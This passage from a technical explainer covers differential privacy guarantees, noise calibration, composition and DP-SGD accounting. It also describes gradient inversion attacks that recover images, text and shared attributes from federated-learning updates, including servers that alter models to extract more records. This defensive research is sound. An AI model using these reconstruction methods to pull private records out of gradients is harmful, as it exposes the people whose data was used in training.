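The same guarantee limits the error rates of a membership test. The trade-off curve gives, for each false positive rate $\alpha$, the lowest false negative rate that any test can achieve. If the output reveals nothing, the attacker can only guess, and the two rates add up to one. If $\beta$ is the false negative rate, an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee means that every test must satisfy

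$$e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\beta\ge 1-\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha+e^{\varepsilon}\beta\ge 1-\delta .$$

For pure differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 5%, the first condition requires a false negative rate of at least 86%, so an attacker can detect at most 14% of members.

These two conditions describe a curve made of straight lines, but most mechanisms have smooth curves that lie above those lines nearly everywhere. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, therefore proposed using the whole curve as the guarantee. They also defined a family of curves with a single parameter, $\mu$. Imagine that the attacker sees one number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 0 if the target is absent and on $\mu$ if the target is present. A mechanism satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian differential privacy if distinguishing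 any two neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as this, which means that the false negative rate is never below

$$G_\mu(\alpha)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For example, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 5% has to set the threshold at 1.645. When $\mu$ is 1, the threshold is 0.645 standard deviations above the centre of the members' curve, and 26% of that curve lies beyond it.

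| $\mu$ | Most members detected at 5% false positives | Most members detected at 0.1% false positives | Lowest error rate if both are equal | Dong and colleagues' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.5% | 40% | reasonably private |
| 1 | 26% | 1.8% | 31% | borderline private |
| 3 | 91% | 46% | 7% | basically non-private |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1% | almost no promise left |

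Visscher and Hill measured their attack on the same scale. In a study of 1,000 people, it could separate members from outsiders by about 7 standard deviations. If the publisher had guaranteed a $\mu$ of 1, no attack on the release could have separated them by more than 1 standard deviation.

### How much noise the guarantee requires

The sensitivity of a statistic is the most that one record can change its exact value, over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. It doesn't depend on the data the organisation holds, so anyone can calculate it without learning anything about that data. For a count of people with some condition, the sensitivity is 1.

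To satisfy pure differential privacy, a publisher can add noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|y|/\lambda}$. Moving this distribution by a distance $\Delta$ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. If $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, choosing $\lambda=\Delta/\varepsilon$ limits the factor to $e^{\varepsilon}$. For a count with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, however large the dataset. Randomised response with the same $\varepsilon$ avoids trusting anyone with the true answers, but an estimate from 1,000 replies then has a standard error of about 27 people.

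Gaussian noise works similarly but fits the $\mu$ guarantee better. Suppose that a publisher releases $\theta(D)$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. On two neighbouring datasets, the outputs follow two bell curves of the same width whose centres are at most $\Delta$ apart. Measured in standard deviations, the distance is at most $\Delta/\sigma$. The mechanism therefore satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian differential privacy if

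$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\mu}.$$

Dong and colleagues show that this amount of noise cannot give a better guarantee, because an attacker can exactly achieve the trade-off curve when two neighbouring datasets are the full $\Delta$ apart.

The same rule works for a list of statistics if $\Delta$ is the straight-line distance between the two possible lists of exact values. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every entry has the same distribution in every direction. The attacker can therefore project the release onto the line joining the two lists and discard the rest, which contains only noise. This leaves a single number with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.

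Suppose now that each of 1,000 people answers $d$ yes-or-no questions, coded +1 and −1, and a statistical office publishes the $d$ averages. Replacing one person's record can change each average by at most $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of people. In the worst case, the new record has the opposite answer to every question, and the list of averages moves by

$$\Delta=\sqrt{d\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^2}=\frac{2\sqrt d}{n}.$$

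When $\mu$ is 1, this is also the standard deviation of the noise that the office must add to each average. Even without noise, an average over 1,000 randomly chosen people typically differs from the population's average by about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, when opinion is evenly divided.

| Number of averages | Noise in each | Noise compared with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.06 times |
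| 100 | 0.02 | 0.6 times |
| 250 | 0.03 | equal |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 2 times |
| 50,000 | 0.45 | 14 times |

With 100 averages, the noise raises the typical total error from 0.032 to 0.037, which would make little difference to a researcher studying the population. With 50,000 averages, the figures are nearly useless. If half the people answer yes to a question, the office might easily publish 28% or 72%. The noise equals the sampling error when $d$ is $n/4$, so an office would need answers from 200,000 people to keep the noise in 50,000 averages as low as the sampling error.

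The worst-case bound predicts the success of a more ordinary attack fairly well for a long table but poorly for a short one. Assume that the answers are independent, and that an attacker knows the target's answers and the population's averages but no other participant's record. If the office published 50,000 exact averages, the tracing attack would separate members from outsiders by 7 standard deviations. The noise reduces this to 0.5, compared with a bound of 1. The bound is twice as large because it covers replacing the target with someone who gives the opposite answer to every question, while an ordinary outsider agrees with the target on about half of them. With only 100 averages, the attack would achieve a separation of 0.32 without noise and 0.27 with it, although the bound is still 1. In a short table, the unknown answers of the other 999 people hide the target better than the noise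 does.

Laplace noise has to be much larger for long lists. Its scale depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all the entries, which is $2d/n$ here, rather than on the straight-line distance. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the scale would be 0.2 for 100 averages. For 50,000 averages it would be 100, even though the true averages all lie between −1 and 1.

Publishing more figures does not always require more noise. If a census office counts people by county and age group, each person belongs to only one cell of the table. Adding or removing someone changes one count by 1, so the noise in each cell can stay the same whether the table has ten cells or a million. Other statistics have unbounded sensitivity. One very large income could move an average by any amount, so the office must cap incomes before averaging them. Gradients can also be arbitrarily large, so DP-SGD, the standard way of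 training a neural network with differential privacy, limits the length of each example's gradient before adding noise.

### Why Gaussian noise needs delta

With Gaussian noise, no finite $\varepsilon$ covers every output. The ratio between two shifted bell curves keeps growing towards the tails, so a sufficiently extreme output can be strong evidence for one dataset over the other. Such outputs are rare, and $\delta$ makes room for them. Dong and colleagues give the exact conversion. A mechanism satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian differential privacy if and only if it satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy for every $\varepsilon\ge 0$ with

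$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\Pr[Z>t]-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Z>t+\mu],\qquad t=\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}-\frac{\mu}{2},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

For a single mechanism with $\mu = 1$, this gives a $\delta$ of 0.13 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, about 0.0015 when $\varepsilon$ is 3, and 0.00001 when $\varepsilon$ is 4.4.

Organisations usually report only one pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which can make a mechanism look much worse than it is. From an $\varepsilon$ of 4.4 and a $\delta$ of 0.00001 alone, a reader could conclude that an attacker might detect 99% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. The full curve for a $\mu$ of 1 limits detection to 26% at the same false positive rate. The reported $\varepsilon$ bounds the evidence an attacker could get from all but the rarest outputs, and a typical output gives much less. If the target is present, the logarithm of the evidence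 ratio follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, even in the worst case. A typical output therefore multiplies the attacker's odds by about 1.6, raising a prior of 1% to 1.6%. Only about one release in 4,000 multiplies them by more than 55.

### Further processing and repeated releases

Nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the output further unless they use the protected data again. If a calculation on the output made it easier to tell two neighbouring datasets apart, an attacker could have performed it on the original output, so the original guarantee must already have allowed for it. The guarantee therefore holds against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and the publisher can safely round the results or correct impossible values such as negative counts. Dividing a noisy total by the exact number of people in the dataset can weaken the guarantee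 if that number is confidential, because the calculation then uses protected data.

Composition describes how privacy guarantees combine when an organisation releases several results from the same data. Under pure differential privacy the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, because each release can multiply the attacker's odds by its own factor. With the allowance included, Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that $T$ releases, each with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, together satisfy the guarantee with $T\varepsilon$ and $T\delta$, even if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. An organisation can therefore set a total budget and stop answering when the analyst has used it up. Composition also applies when organisations do not coordinate. If two hospitals treat some of the same patients and each publishes results with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, those patients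 still have a guarantee with an $\varepsilon$ of 2. Dwork and colleagues note that many other natural definitions of privacy do not provide this assurance.

With Gaussian differential privacy, it is the squares that add up:

$$\mu_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+\dots+\mu_T^2}.$$

An office that publishes 100 averages, each with a $\mu$ of 0.1, has a total $\mu$ of 1. This agrees with the table above, since an average with a sensitivity of 0.002 and a $\mu$ of 0.1 needs noise of 0.02. The squares of the $\mu$ values add because the noise in different releases is independent and partly cancels when an attacker combines the releases, as it did when Homer and colleagues combined many weak markers. But after 36 releases with a $\mu$ of 1 each, the total is 6 and hardly any protection remains.

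Adding values of $\varepsilon$ is safe but often very pessimistic. Ten releases, each with a pure $\varepsilon$ of 0.32, have a sum of 3.2, which would allow an attacker to detect 96% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. Dong and colleagues calculated the exact trade-off curve for the ten releases combined and found that it lies within 0.013 of the curve for a $\mu$ of 1, so the true limit is about 26%. They also proved that when many releases each reveal very little, their combined trade-off curve approaches the curve for some $\mu$, much as the sum of many small random errors approaches a bell curve. Training a neural network involves thousands of small noisy steps, so the method used to combine them determines whether the resulting guarantee is useful.

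### Facts about the population

Differential privacy does not protect people from general findings such as the link between smoking and cancer, which affect smokers whether or not they took part in the study. In a parable by Dwork (2011), a study that finds this link raises a smoker's insurance premium but also leads her to join a programme to stop smoking.

The bound on posterior odds assumes that the attacker either knows the other records or thinks them unrelated to the target's. The insurer in the parable meets neither condition. It did not know how dangerous smoking was, so other smokers' records were informative about Mary, and her odds can grow by more than the bound allows. If the insurer thought Mary had a 5% chance of lung disease and raised this to 20% after reading the study, her odds grew almost fivefold, even if the study had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

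We can avoid this problem by comparing what the insurer would conclude from the same published results if the study had used Mary's record and if it had not. If the insurer would put her risk at 20% when the study did not use her record, then with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 it must put the risk between 17% and 23% when the study did. The odds can differ by a factor of up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$, because her record can change both the probability of the results if she is ill and their probability if she is healthy. This bound holds however closely the insurer thinks Mary resembles the other participants.

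*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) criticises the older practice of comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a release, because this comparison counts everything the attacker learns as a breach, including general knowledge. The same issue arose in a public dispute in 2021, when the US Census Bureau released demonstration data from its new system. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, specialists in differential privacy and cryptography accused a working paper on the system's effect on redistricting of making a common but serious mistake. Judging whether a system protects privacy therefore requires asking what an attacker could have inferred without the person's record, as well as whether the attacker guessed correctly.

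### Facts about the whole dataset

Differential privacy does not help an organization hide a statistic of its whole dataset, such as a hospital's infection rate or a company's average sale. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) explains why. Suppose everyone adds random noise with an average of zero to their own value before handing it over. The noise can make it hard to tell whether a particular person took part, but it largely cancels in the average, which becomes more accurate as the number of records grows. If each person's noise has a standard deviation of 10, the average over a million people is off by only about 0.01.

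Similarly, a gradient with enough noise to hide any one training example may still reveal an attribute that the whole batch shares. Some definitions protect properties of a whole dataset, but Wang and colleagues note that they can require a lot of noise. The mechanism has to make entire distributions look alike, and distributions with similar averages may differ in many other ways.

### Secrets that several records share

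The guarantee protects one record at a time, so it is weaker for a secret that appears in several. If two datasets differ in $k$ records, a chain of $k$ single-record changes connects them, and each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. Under pure differential privacy, the guarantee for the whole group is therefore $k\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 for a single training example and a message appears in eight examples, $\varepsilon$ for the message is 8. An attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that the message was in the training data could become up to 97% sure of it.

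The allowance grows faster still. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in E]\le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2)\in E]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta ,$$

and each further record adds another, larger term. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, a group of ten records has an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and a $\delta$ of about 0.13, which is almost no guarantee. Gaussian differential privacy gives a simpler result, since a guarantee of $\mu$ for one record becomes $k\mu$ for a group of $k$. Repeated records therefore weaken the guarantee faster than repeated releases do. Four releases double $\mu$, while four copies of a secret in one release quadruple it, because the copies all push the result in the same direction.

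An organisation can avoid part of this problem by treating everything that belongs to one person as a single record. A guarantee for individual text messages gives little protection to someone who contributed 200 of them. A per-person guarantee covers all 200 but requires more noise. This works less well when a secret does not belong to a single person or file. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) considers a trading company that trains a code-completion model on its own software. A secret trading algorithm may occur in many files, and one file may contain several secrets. The paper's method chooses how often to sample each file so that no secret appears more often than its required level of protection allows. This required about one-eighth as much noise as training on all the files without such a selection.

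## What an unprotected gradient reveals about its batch

If a client in federated learning computes a gradient on a single example and sends it to the server without added noise, the server can often recover that example exactly by division.

### A batch of one

Many neural networks contain a fully connected layer, which consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, called the bias:

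$$z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_dx_d+b .$$

The weights and the bias affect the loss $\ell$ only through $z$. If $c$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k}=c\,x_k,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_k=\frac{\partial \ell/\partial w_k}{\partial \ell/\partial b}.$$

Suppose a client trains on an image of three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and $c$ is −0.4. The client sends −0.08, −0.20 and −0.36 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. The server can recover the image without knowing its label by dividing each of the first three numbers by the fourth. Likewise, in the hospital example, dividing one of patient A's gradient entries by the other gave A's age because A's smoking status was 1, so the smoking weight acted as a bias.

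Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, credit Phong and colleagues with first showing that gradients leak data in this way. The division works on any neuron whose $c$ is not zero. Most fully connected layers apply the ReLU function, which passes on positive values of $z$ and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with a negative $z$ has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and reveals nothing. But a layer may have a thousand neurons, and the attacker needs only one whose gradient is not zero.

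### Several examples in one sum

With a larger batch, each gradient entry is a sum over examples, and the same division gives

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\,x_i}{\sum_i c_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the error term of example $i$. The result is a weighted average of the examples, but some of the weights may be negative, so it need not resemble any of them. If the hospital's model had a bias, the three patients would have error terms of 3, −1 and 0. The age entries would add up to 120 − 60 = 60 and the bias entries to 2. Dividing them gives an age of 30, although the youngest patient is 40.

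ReLU can undo this mixing. If a neuron activates for only one example in the batch, the other examples add zero to its sums, and the division returns that one example exactly. Boenisch and colleagues pointed out that clients can therefore reveal individual examples to the server even when they average gradients over a large batch and everyone follows the protocol.

If neurons responded at random, with an even chance of responding to each of 100 examples, the probability that a given neuron responded to exactly one would be about $10^{-28}$. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) explain that in real networks, however, a neuron's response depends largely on how well its weights match the average image in the batch. Some neurons match it so badly that they respond only to unusual images.

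Geometry also limits which examples a neuron can single out. If each example is a point in space, a neuron responds to every point on one side of a flat boundary. A point surrounded by others can never be the only one on that side. This protects many records in tables with few columns, but it protects images much less, because they have thousands of dimensions.

### Searching for a batch that fits

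Other attacks invert gradients by searching for the data that produced them. Deep Leakage from Gradients (Zhu and colleagues, 2019) starts with a random image and label, computes the gradient they would produce, and keeps adjusting both until this gradient matches the real one. It recovered images of 32 by 32 pixels, but only from networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues reconstructed single photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 categories.

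*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to batches of 8 to 48 ImageNet photographs. Its attack, GradInversion, first infers which categories are in the batch from the signs of the gradient in the network's last layer. It then turns random noise into a batch of images whose average gradient matches the one the client sent. Many images fit almost equally well, so the attack also penalises unnatural ones, partly by comparing the network's internal values for them with stored averages from training. It runs several searches from different random starting points and pulls each one towards their average. The reconstructions from ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, were inexact but detailed enough to recognise individual photographs.

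GradInversion assumes that no two images in the batch belong to the same category. Yin and colleagues say this generally holds for random batches much smaller than 1,000. If all categories are equally common, it holds for about 97% of random batches of 8 but only about a third of random batches of 48. The assumption would also fail for a phone whose owner mostly photographs the same dog.

Searches for a batch that would produce the observed gradient often fail. Boenisch and colleagues explain that different batches can have nearly identical gradients, and that searches from different starting points end at different images. Several research groups concluded that a gradient alone does not contain enough information to identify its batch, so an attacker must also know what realistic data looks like.

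*Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) showed that this conclusion was wrong for a broad class of networks. The gradient may determine the batch even if a search cannot find it. A batch of $B$ examples with $d$ input numbers and one label each has $B(d+1)$ unknowns, and the gradient supplies one equation per parameter. To recover the batch without prior knowledge, an attacker therefore needs the network to have at least as many parameters as there are unknowns. For full-size photographs and ResNet-50's roughly 25 million parameters, this would limit the batch to about 170 images.

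Wang and colleagues proved that one gradient can be enough to recover the examples in a batch, using a fully connected network with random weights. The gradient gives the attacker one measurement per neuron, the sum of that neuron's responses to all the examples, weighted by their errors. The attacker knows the neurons' weights and can combine many such measurements to estimate a weighted sum, over the examples, of the product $x_ax_bx_c$ for every choice of three input numbers. Unlike a weighted sum of the examples themselves, which can be split in endless ways, these sums of triple products can be split into separate examples in only one way, provided that no example is a combination of the others.

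The proof requires somewhat more neurons than inputs, by a factor that grows with the batch size, and assumes a particular choice of output weights. The general problem is NP-complete even for a single example, so an efficient attack on every network is unlikely. But the result shows that a failed search is poor evidence that a gradient is safe. It also shows that the leak does not depend on memorisation, since the network is untrained.

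### Recovering images one after another

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found a more effective way to use neurons that respond to a single example. Suppose one neuron responds only to image A, another to A and B, and a third to A, B and C. Once the server has recovered A, it can calculate A's contribution to the other two neurons' gradients and subtract it. The second neuron's gradient then contains only B, so the server can recover B and subtract its contribution from the third, which leaves C. Luby transform codes, which rebuild a damaged transmission from sums of its pieces, work the same way.

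The server needs the label of candidate image A to calculate A's contribution to the gradient, so it tries every label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed gradient. If no label does, the candidate is a mixture of images and the server discards it. An attacker can therefore be confident that a recovered image is real without seeing the client's data.

The table gives the average share of each batch that the attack recovered when the server observed only the gradient of an honestly initialised network.

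| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| HARUS, phone motion sensors | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The attack recovered fewer images from larger batches, not just a smaller share. It recovered about 121 ImageNet photographs from a batch of 128, 45 from a batch of 256 and 7 from a batch of 1,024. The number drops sharply because each round of subtraction has to expose new images for the next round to recover. In one batch of 256, successive rounds recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images, after which no remaining neuron responded to exactly one of the remaining images. The images recovered first were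 unusual, often darker than the rest.

These results are the strongest yet for a server that follows the protocol, but the conditions favour the attacker. The network had random weights and a fully connected first layer of 1,000 neurons, and the server received the gradient of a single batch at high numerical precision. Many image classifiers start with convolutional layers, and clients often take several training steps before sending an update. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave both cases to future work.

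A dishonest server can recover more of a batch by changing the model before sending it out. Boenisch and colleagues altered the weights so that more neurons each responded to only one example, and recovered over half of the ImageNet photographs in batches of 100. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi changed the biases and recovered 98% of a batch of 300. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked tabular data, where a false reconstruction is much harder to spot than in a photograph. Their server queries the client over several rounds and uses an algebraic test to check that it has isolated exactly one record. The attack recovered exact records from large batches, but it only works if the client computes its gradients on the same data each time and accepts the altered models without checking them.

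### Text

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each one as a vector. In certain layers, every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors for the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has entries, these sums cover only some of the possible directions. The vector of a token that was not in the batch will almost certainly point in a different direction, so the attacker can test whether a token was in the batch by checking whether its vector points in one of the covered directions.

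In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) used this fact to guide a search for the text. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, with passages of 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. The attack scored 98.8 for a single passage and 92.2 for a batch of eight, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many tokens the reconstruction shares with the original. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the attacker can use earlier tokens to help recover each later one.

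The attack did less well on EmbeddingGemma, in which every token's vector can depend on the whole passage. It scored about 60 for a batch of 16 short passages. For one passage of 256 tokens it scored 64.5, but only 26.5 when token order counted, so the attacker would have learned many of the words but little about their order. The method assumes that the attacker knows the number of passages and their lengths. It stops working once the batch has about as many tokens as each vector has entries, because the sums then cover every direction.

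*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reports recovering meaningful text from gradients averaged over as many as 128 examples. That is a lower standard than recovering nearly every token, but an attacker may want only a few readable sentences from a batch of private messages.

### Infinite epsilon at every batch size

A passive attacker recovers nearly all the ImageNet photographs in a batch of 64 but fewer than one in a hundred in a batch of 1,024, although the gradient's epsilon is infinite for both batch sizes.

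A gradient without noise is completely determined by the model and the batch. Take two neighbouring batches $D$ and $D'$ with different gradients, and let the set $E$ in the definition of differential privacy contain only the gradient of $D$. This output has probability 1 for $D$ and 0 for $D'$, so the definition requires

$$1\le e^{\varepsilon}\times 0+\delta .$$

If replacing one record changes an unprotected gradient at all, no finite $\varepsilon$ can satisfy differential privacy unless $\delta$ is 1, and every mechanism satisfies the definition at that value. Replacing one photograph among thousands might change a gradient entry only in its tenth decimal place, and $\varepsilon$ would still be infinite.

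This is the right answer for an attacker who already has 1,023 of the 1,024 photographs, since subtracting their gradients leaves a batch of one. An attacker who has none of the photographs can recover about seven of them with the best passive attack in the table. Epsilon doesn't measure how much harder the task has become for the second attacker, so a client cannot use it to judge whether a larger batch would help.

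### Can other people's data replace the noise?

Clients usually choose their batches at random, and secure aggregation can let the server see only the sum of many clients' updates. Each client's update is then unpredictable to the server and might hide the others without added noise. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) examines when this works.

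Summing users' updates does not always hide an individual's values. For example, if four users' updates are added together and the first three always have zeros in the last quarter of the entries, the server sees the fourth user's values there exactly. If this user replaces one record and those values change, the server can tell the two datasets apart with certainty. Adding more users whose entries are also zero there would not help. Something similar can happen in language models, where some parameters belong to a single word and may receive a gradient only from people who used it.

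More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that a record's gradient must be a combination of the other gradients that could go into the sum if the sum is to hide whether the record was selected. Otherwise the record moves the sum in a direction that no other gradients can produce, and the server can detect it whenever the client selects it. A guarantee with finite epsilon would then need a delta at least as large as the probability of selection. For a client who uses 32 of 1,000 records in each round, delta would have to be at least 0.032, but it should be much smaller than 0.001.

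Meeting this condition is not enough if clients choose ordinary random batches. A finite set of records can form only finitely many batches, and so only finitely many sums. Adding a record usually makes new sums possible.

Other users' data can replace added noise under stricter conditions. Each client must limit the length of its gradients and give all its records random weights from a normal distribution instead of selecting a batch. The updates must also vary in every direction in which a record could change the sum. Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues obtain a finite epsilon. It falls as more users join and as their updates vary more in the direction where they vary least.

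Large neural networks do not usually meet the last condition. If 100 clients have 1,000 records each, their gradients can vary in at most 100,000 directions. A network with a million parameters has at least 900,000 other directions, in which nothing hides a new record. The guarantee would still hold if every possible gradient stayed within the directions that the clients' data covers. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for large networks, whose gradients tend to concentrate in a few directions during training. But to check it, the server would have to see the individual gradients that secure aggregation is supposed to hide. Even then, the check would cover only the clients' current records, while differential privacy has to allow for any record that might replace one of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clients still need to add noise, although the natural variation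 may reduce the amount.

Mutual information, an average-case measure, does improve as more users join, because it gives little weight to unlikely cases such as the one with four users.

### Attributes that the whole batch shares

A short calculation shows how much a larger batch helps an attacker to infer an attribute that all its examples share. Suppose the attribute shifts every example's gradient by $s$, and the examples otherwise differ from one another with standard deviation $v$. The average over $B$ examples still contains the full shift $s$, while the individual differences shrink to about $v/\sqrt B$. The attribute therefore stands out by

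$$\frac{s}{v/\sqrt B}=\frac{s}{v}\sqrt B$$

standard deviations. One example's own peculiarity contributes only about $v/B$ to the average, which is $1/\sqrt B$ standard deviations. Increasing the batch from 16 to 64 makes a single example half as visible and the shared attribute twice as visible. Epsilon is infinite before and after the change, although one risk has fallen and the other has risen.

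Batches with a common attribute are normal in federated learning, since all the messages on a phone may come from one person and all the patients of a maternity clinic may be women. In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning*, the attacker has a small collection of similar records, typically 1,000. The attacker forms batches with and without the attribute and trains a classifier to distinguish them by their gradients.

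Researchers trained one model to predict income from US census records with each person's gender removed. Each batch the attack targeted held 16 people of the same gender. By combining gradients from several rounds of training, the attack distinguished batches of men from batches of women with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It still scored 0.92 when the attacker had only 100 records of their own.

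The attack can infer attributes that are irrelevant to the model's task. Against another model, trained to recognise emotions in speech, the attack on the speaker's gender scored 0.90, even though gender had almost no correlation with emotion. Identifying the speaker from five candidates was much harder, with a score of 0.68 for batches of eight recordings.

The researchers also tried to infer what share of a batch had a given attribute. Their three other attacks tried to infer attributes in the data, attributes left out of it, and the user's identity. All four worked better as the batch grew. For those three, however, the researchers deliberately built every batch from examples that had the same attribute or came from the same person, so a larger batch would not necessarily put a client with more varied data at greater risk.

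## Applying the guarantee to gradients: clipping, noise and accounting

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits how far any one example can move the gradient and adds noise to it. Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google introduced its present form in 2016 in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*.

### One step of DP-SGD

In each step, the trainer does five things:

1. Put each record into the batch with a fixed probability $q$, independently of the other records.
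2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shortening every gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$ without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by a fixed number $b$, usually the expected batch size, and update the parameters with the result.

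If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $S$ is the batch and $Z$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each parameter, the trainer uses

$$\tilde g=\frac1b\left(\sum_{i\in S}g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\sigma C\,Z\right).$$

Clipping bounds the otherwise unknown sensitivity of the gradient sum by a constant $C$, which the trainer can choose without looking at the data. Adding or removing a record then moves the sum by at most $C$, whatever the record contains and however badly the model predicts it. Replacing a record can move the sum by $2C$, so a guarantee defined by replacing records needs twice the noise.

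If every record is in the batch, the sum has a sensitivity of $C$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, so one step satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with

$$\mu=\frac{C}{\sigma C}=\frac1\sigma .$$

$C$ cancels out, so it affects only accuracy. A small $C$ distorts the gradients more, while a large $C$ means more noise.

In the hospital model with two parameters, patient A's gradient had entries of 120 and 3, patient B's had −60 and 0, and the third patient's was zero. If the clipping length is 10, A's entries become about 9.997 and 0.25, and B's become −10 and 0. The exact sum was 60 and 3, but the clipped sum is almost 0 and 0.25, so the model learns almost nothing about age from this batch. Clipping alone doesn't hide A's age, because it shrinks both entries by the same factor. In a batch containing only A, dividing 9.997 by 0.25 still gives 40. With $\sigma=1$, the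 noise has a standard deviation of 10 in each entry, so an attacker can no longer recover the age by dividing. That much noise also makes a sum over only three patients useless for training, so DP-SGD needs large batches.

Clipping also makes training take more computation, because DP-SGD has to measure the length of each example's gradient, while ordinary software computes only the sum of the gradients. In federated learning, the trainer can clip each person's whole update instead of each example's gradient, and the guarantee then covers everything that person contributed.

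### Adding up thousands of steps

Training repeats this step thousands of times. Since the squares of the $\mu$ values add up, $T$ steps on the full dataset give

$$\mu_{\text{total}}=\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 steps, $\mu$ is 100, which is no protection at all. A $\mu$ of 1 would require a $\sigma$ of 100.

Random batches greatly reduce how much each step reveals about a record. If a record enters a batch with a probability of 1%, the output doesn't depend on it in 99% of steps, and the attacker doesn't know which steps these are. When every record is in the batch, an attacker with a 5% false positive rate can identify at most 26% of members from a single step with $\sigma=1$. With 1% sampling, the limit falls to 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 26%, or about 5.2%, barely above the 5% achieved by guessing.

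The central limit theorem gives an estimate for many such steps. Suppose $r$ is the ratio by which a step's output would favour the record's presence if the attacker knew that the record, if present, was in that batch. Since the attacker doesn't know this, the actual ratio is $1-q+qr$, and its logarithm is roughly $q(r-1)$ when $q$ is small. If the record is absent, $r$ has a variance of $e^{1/\sigma^2}-1$, so the total log evidence from $T$ steps has a variance of about $Tq^2(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)$. In Gaussian differential privacy the log evidence has a variance of $\mu^2$, which gives

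$$\mu\approx q\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)} .$$

The table applies both formulas to 10,000 steps.

| $\sigma$ | $\mu$ with every record in every step | $\mu$ with a random 1% in each step | Most members detected at 5% false positives, with random batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.3 | 37% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.53 | 13% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.25 | 8% |

A $\mu$ of 1.3 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 6 when $\delta$ is 0.00001.

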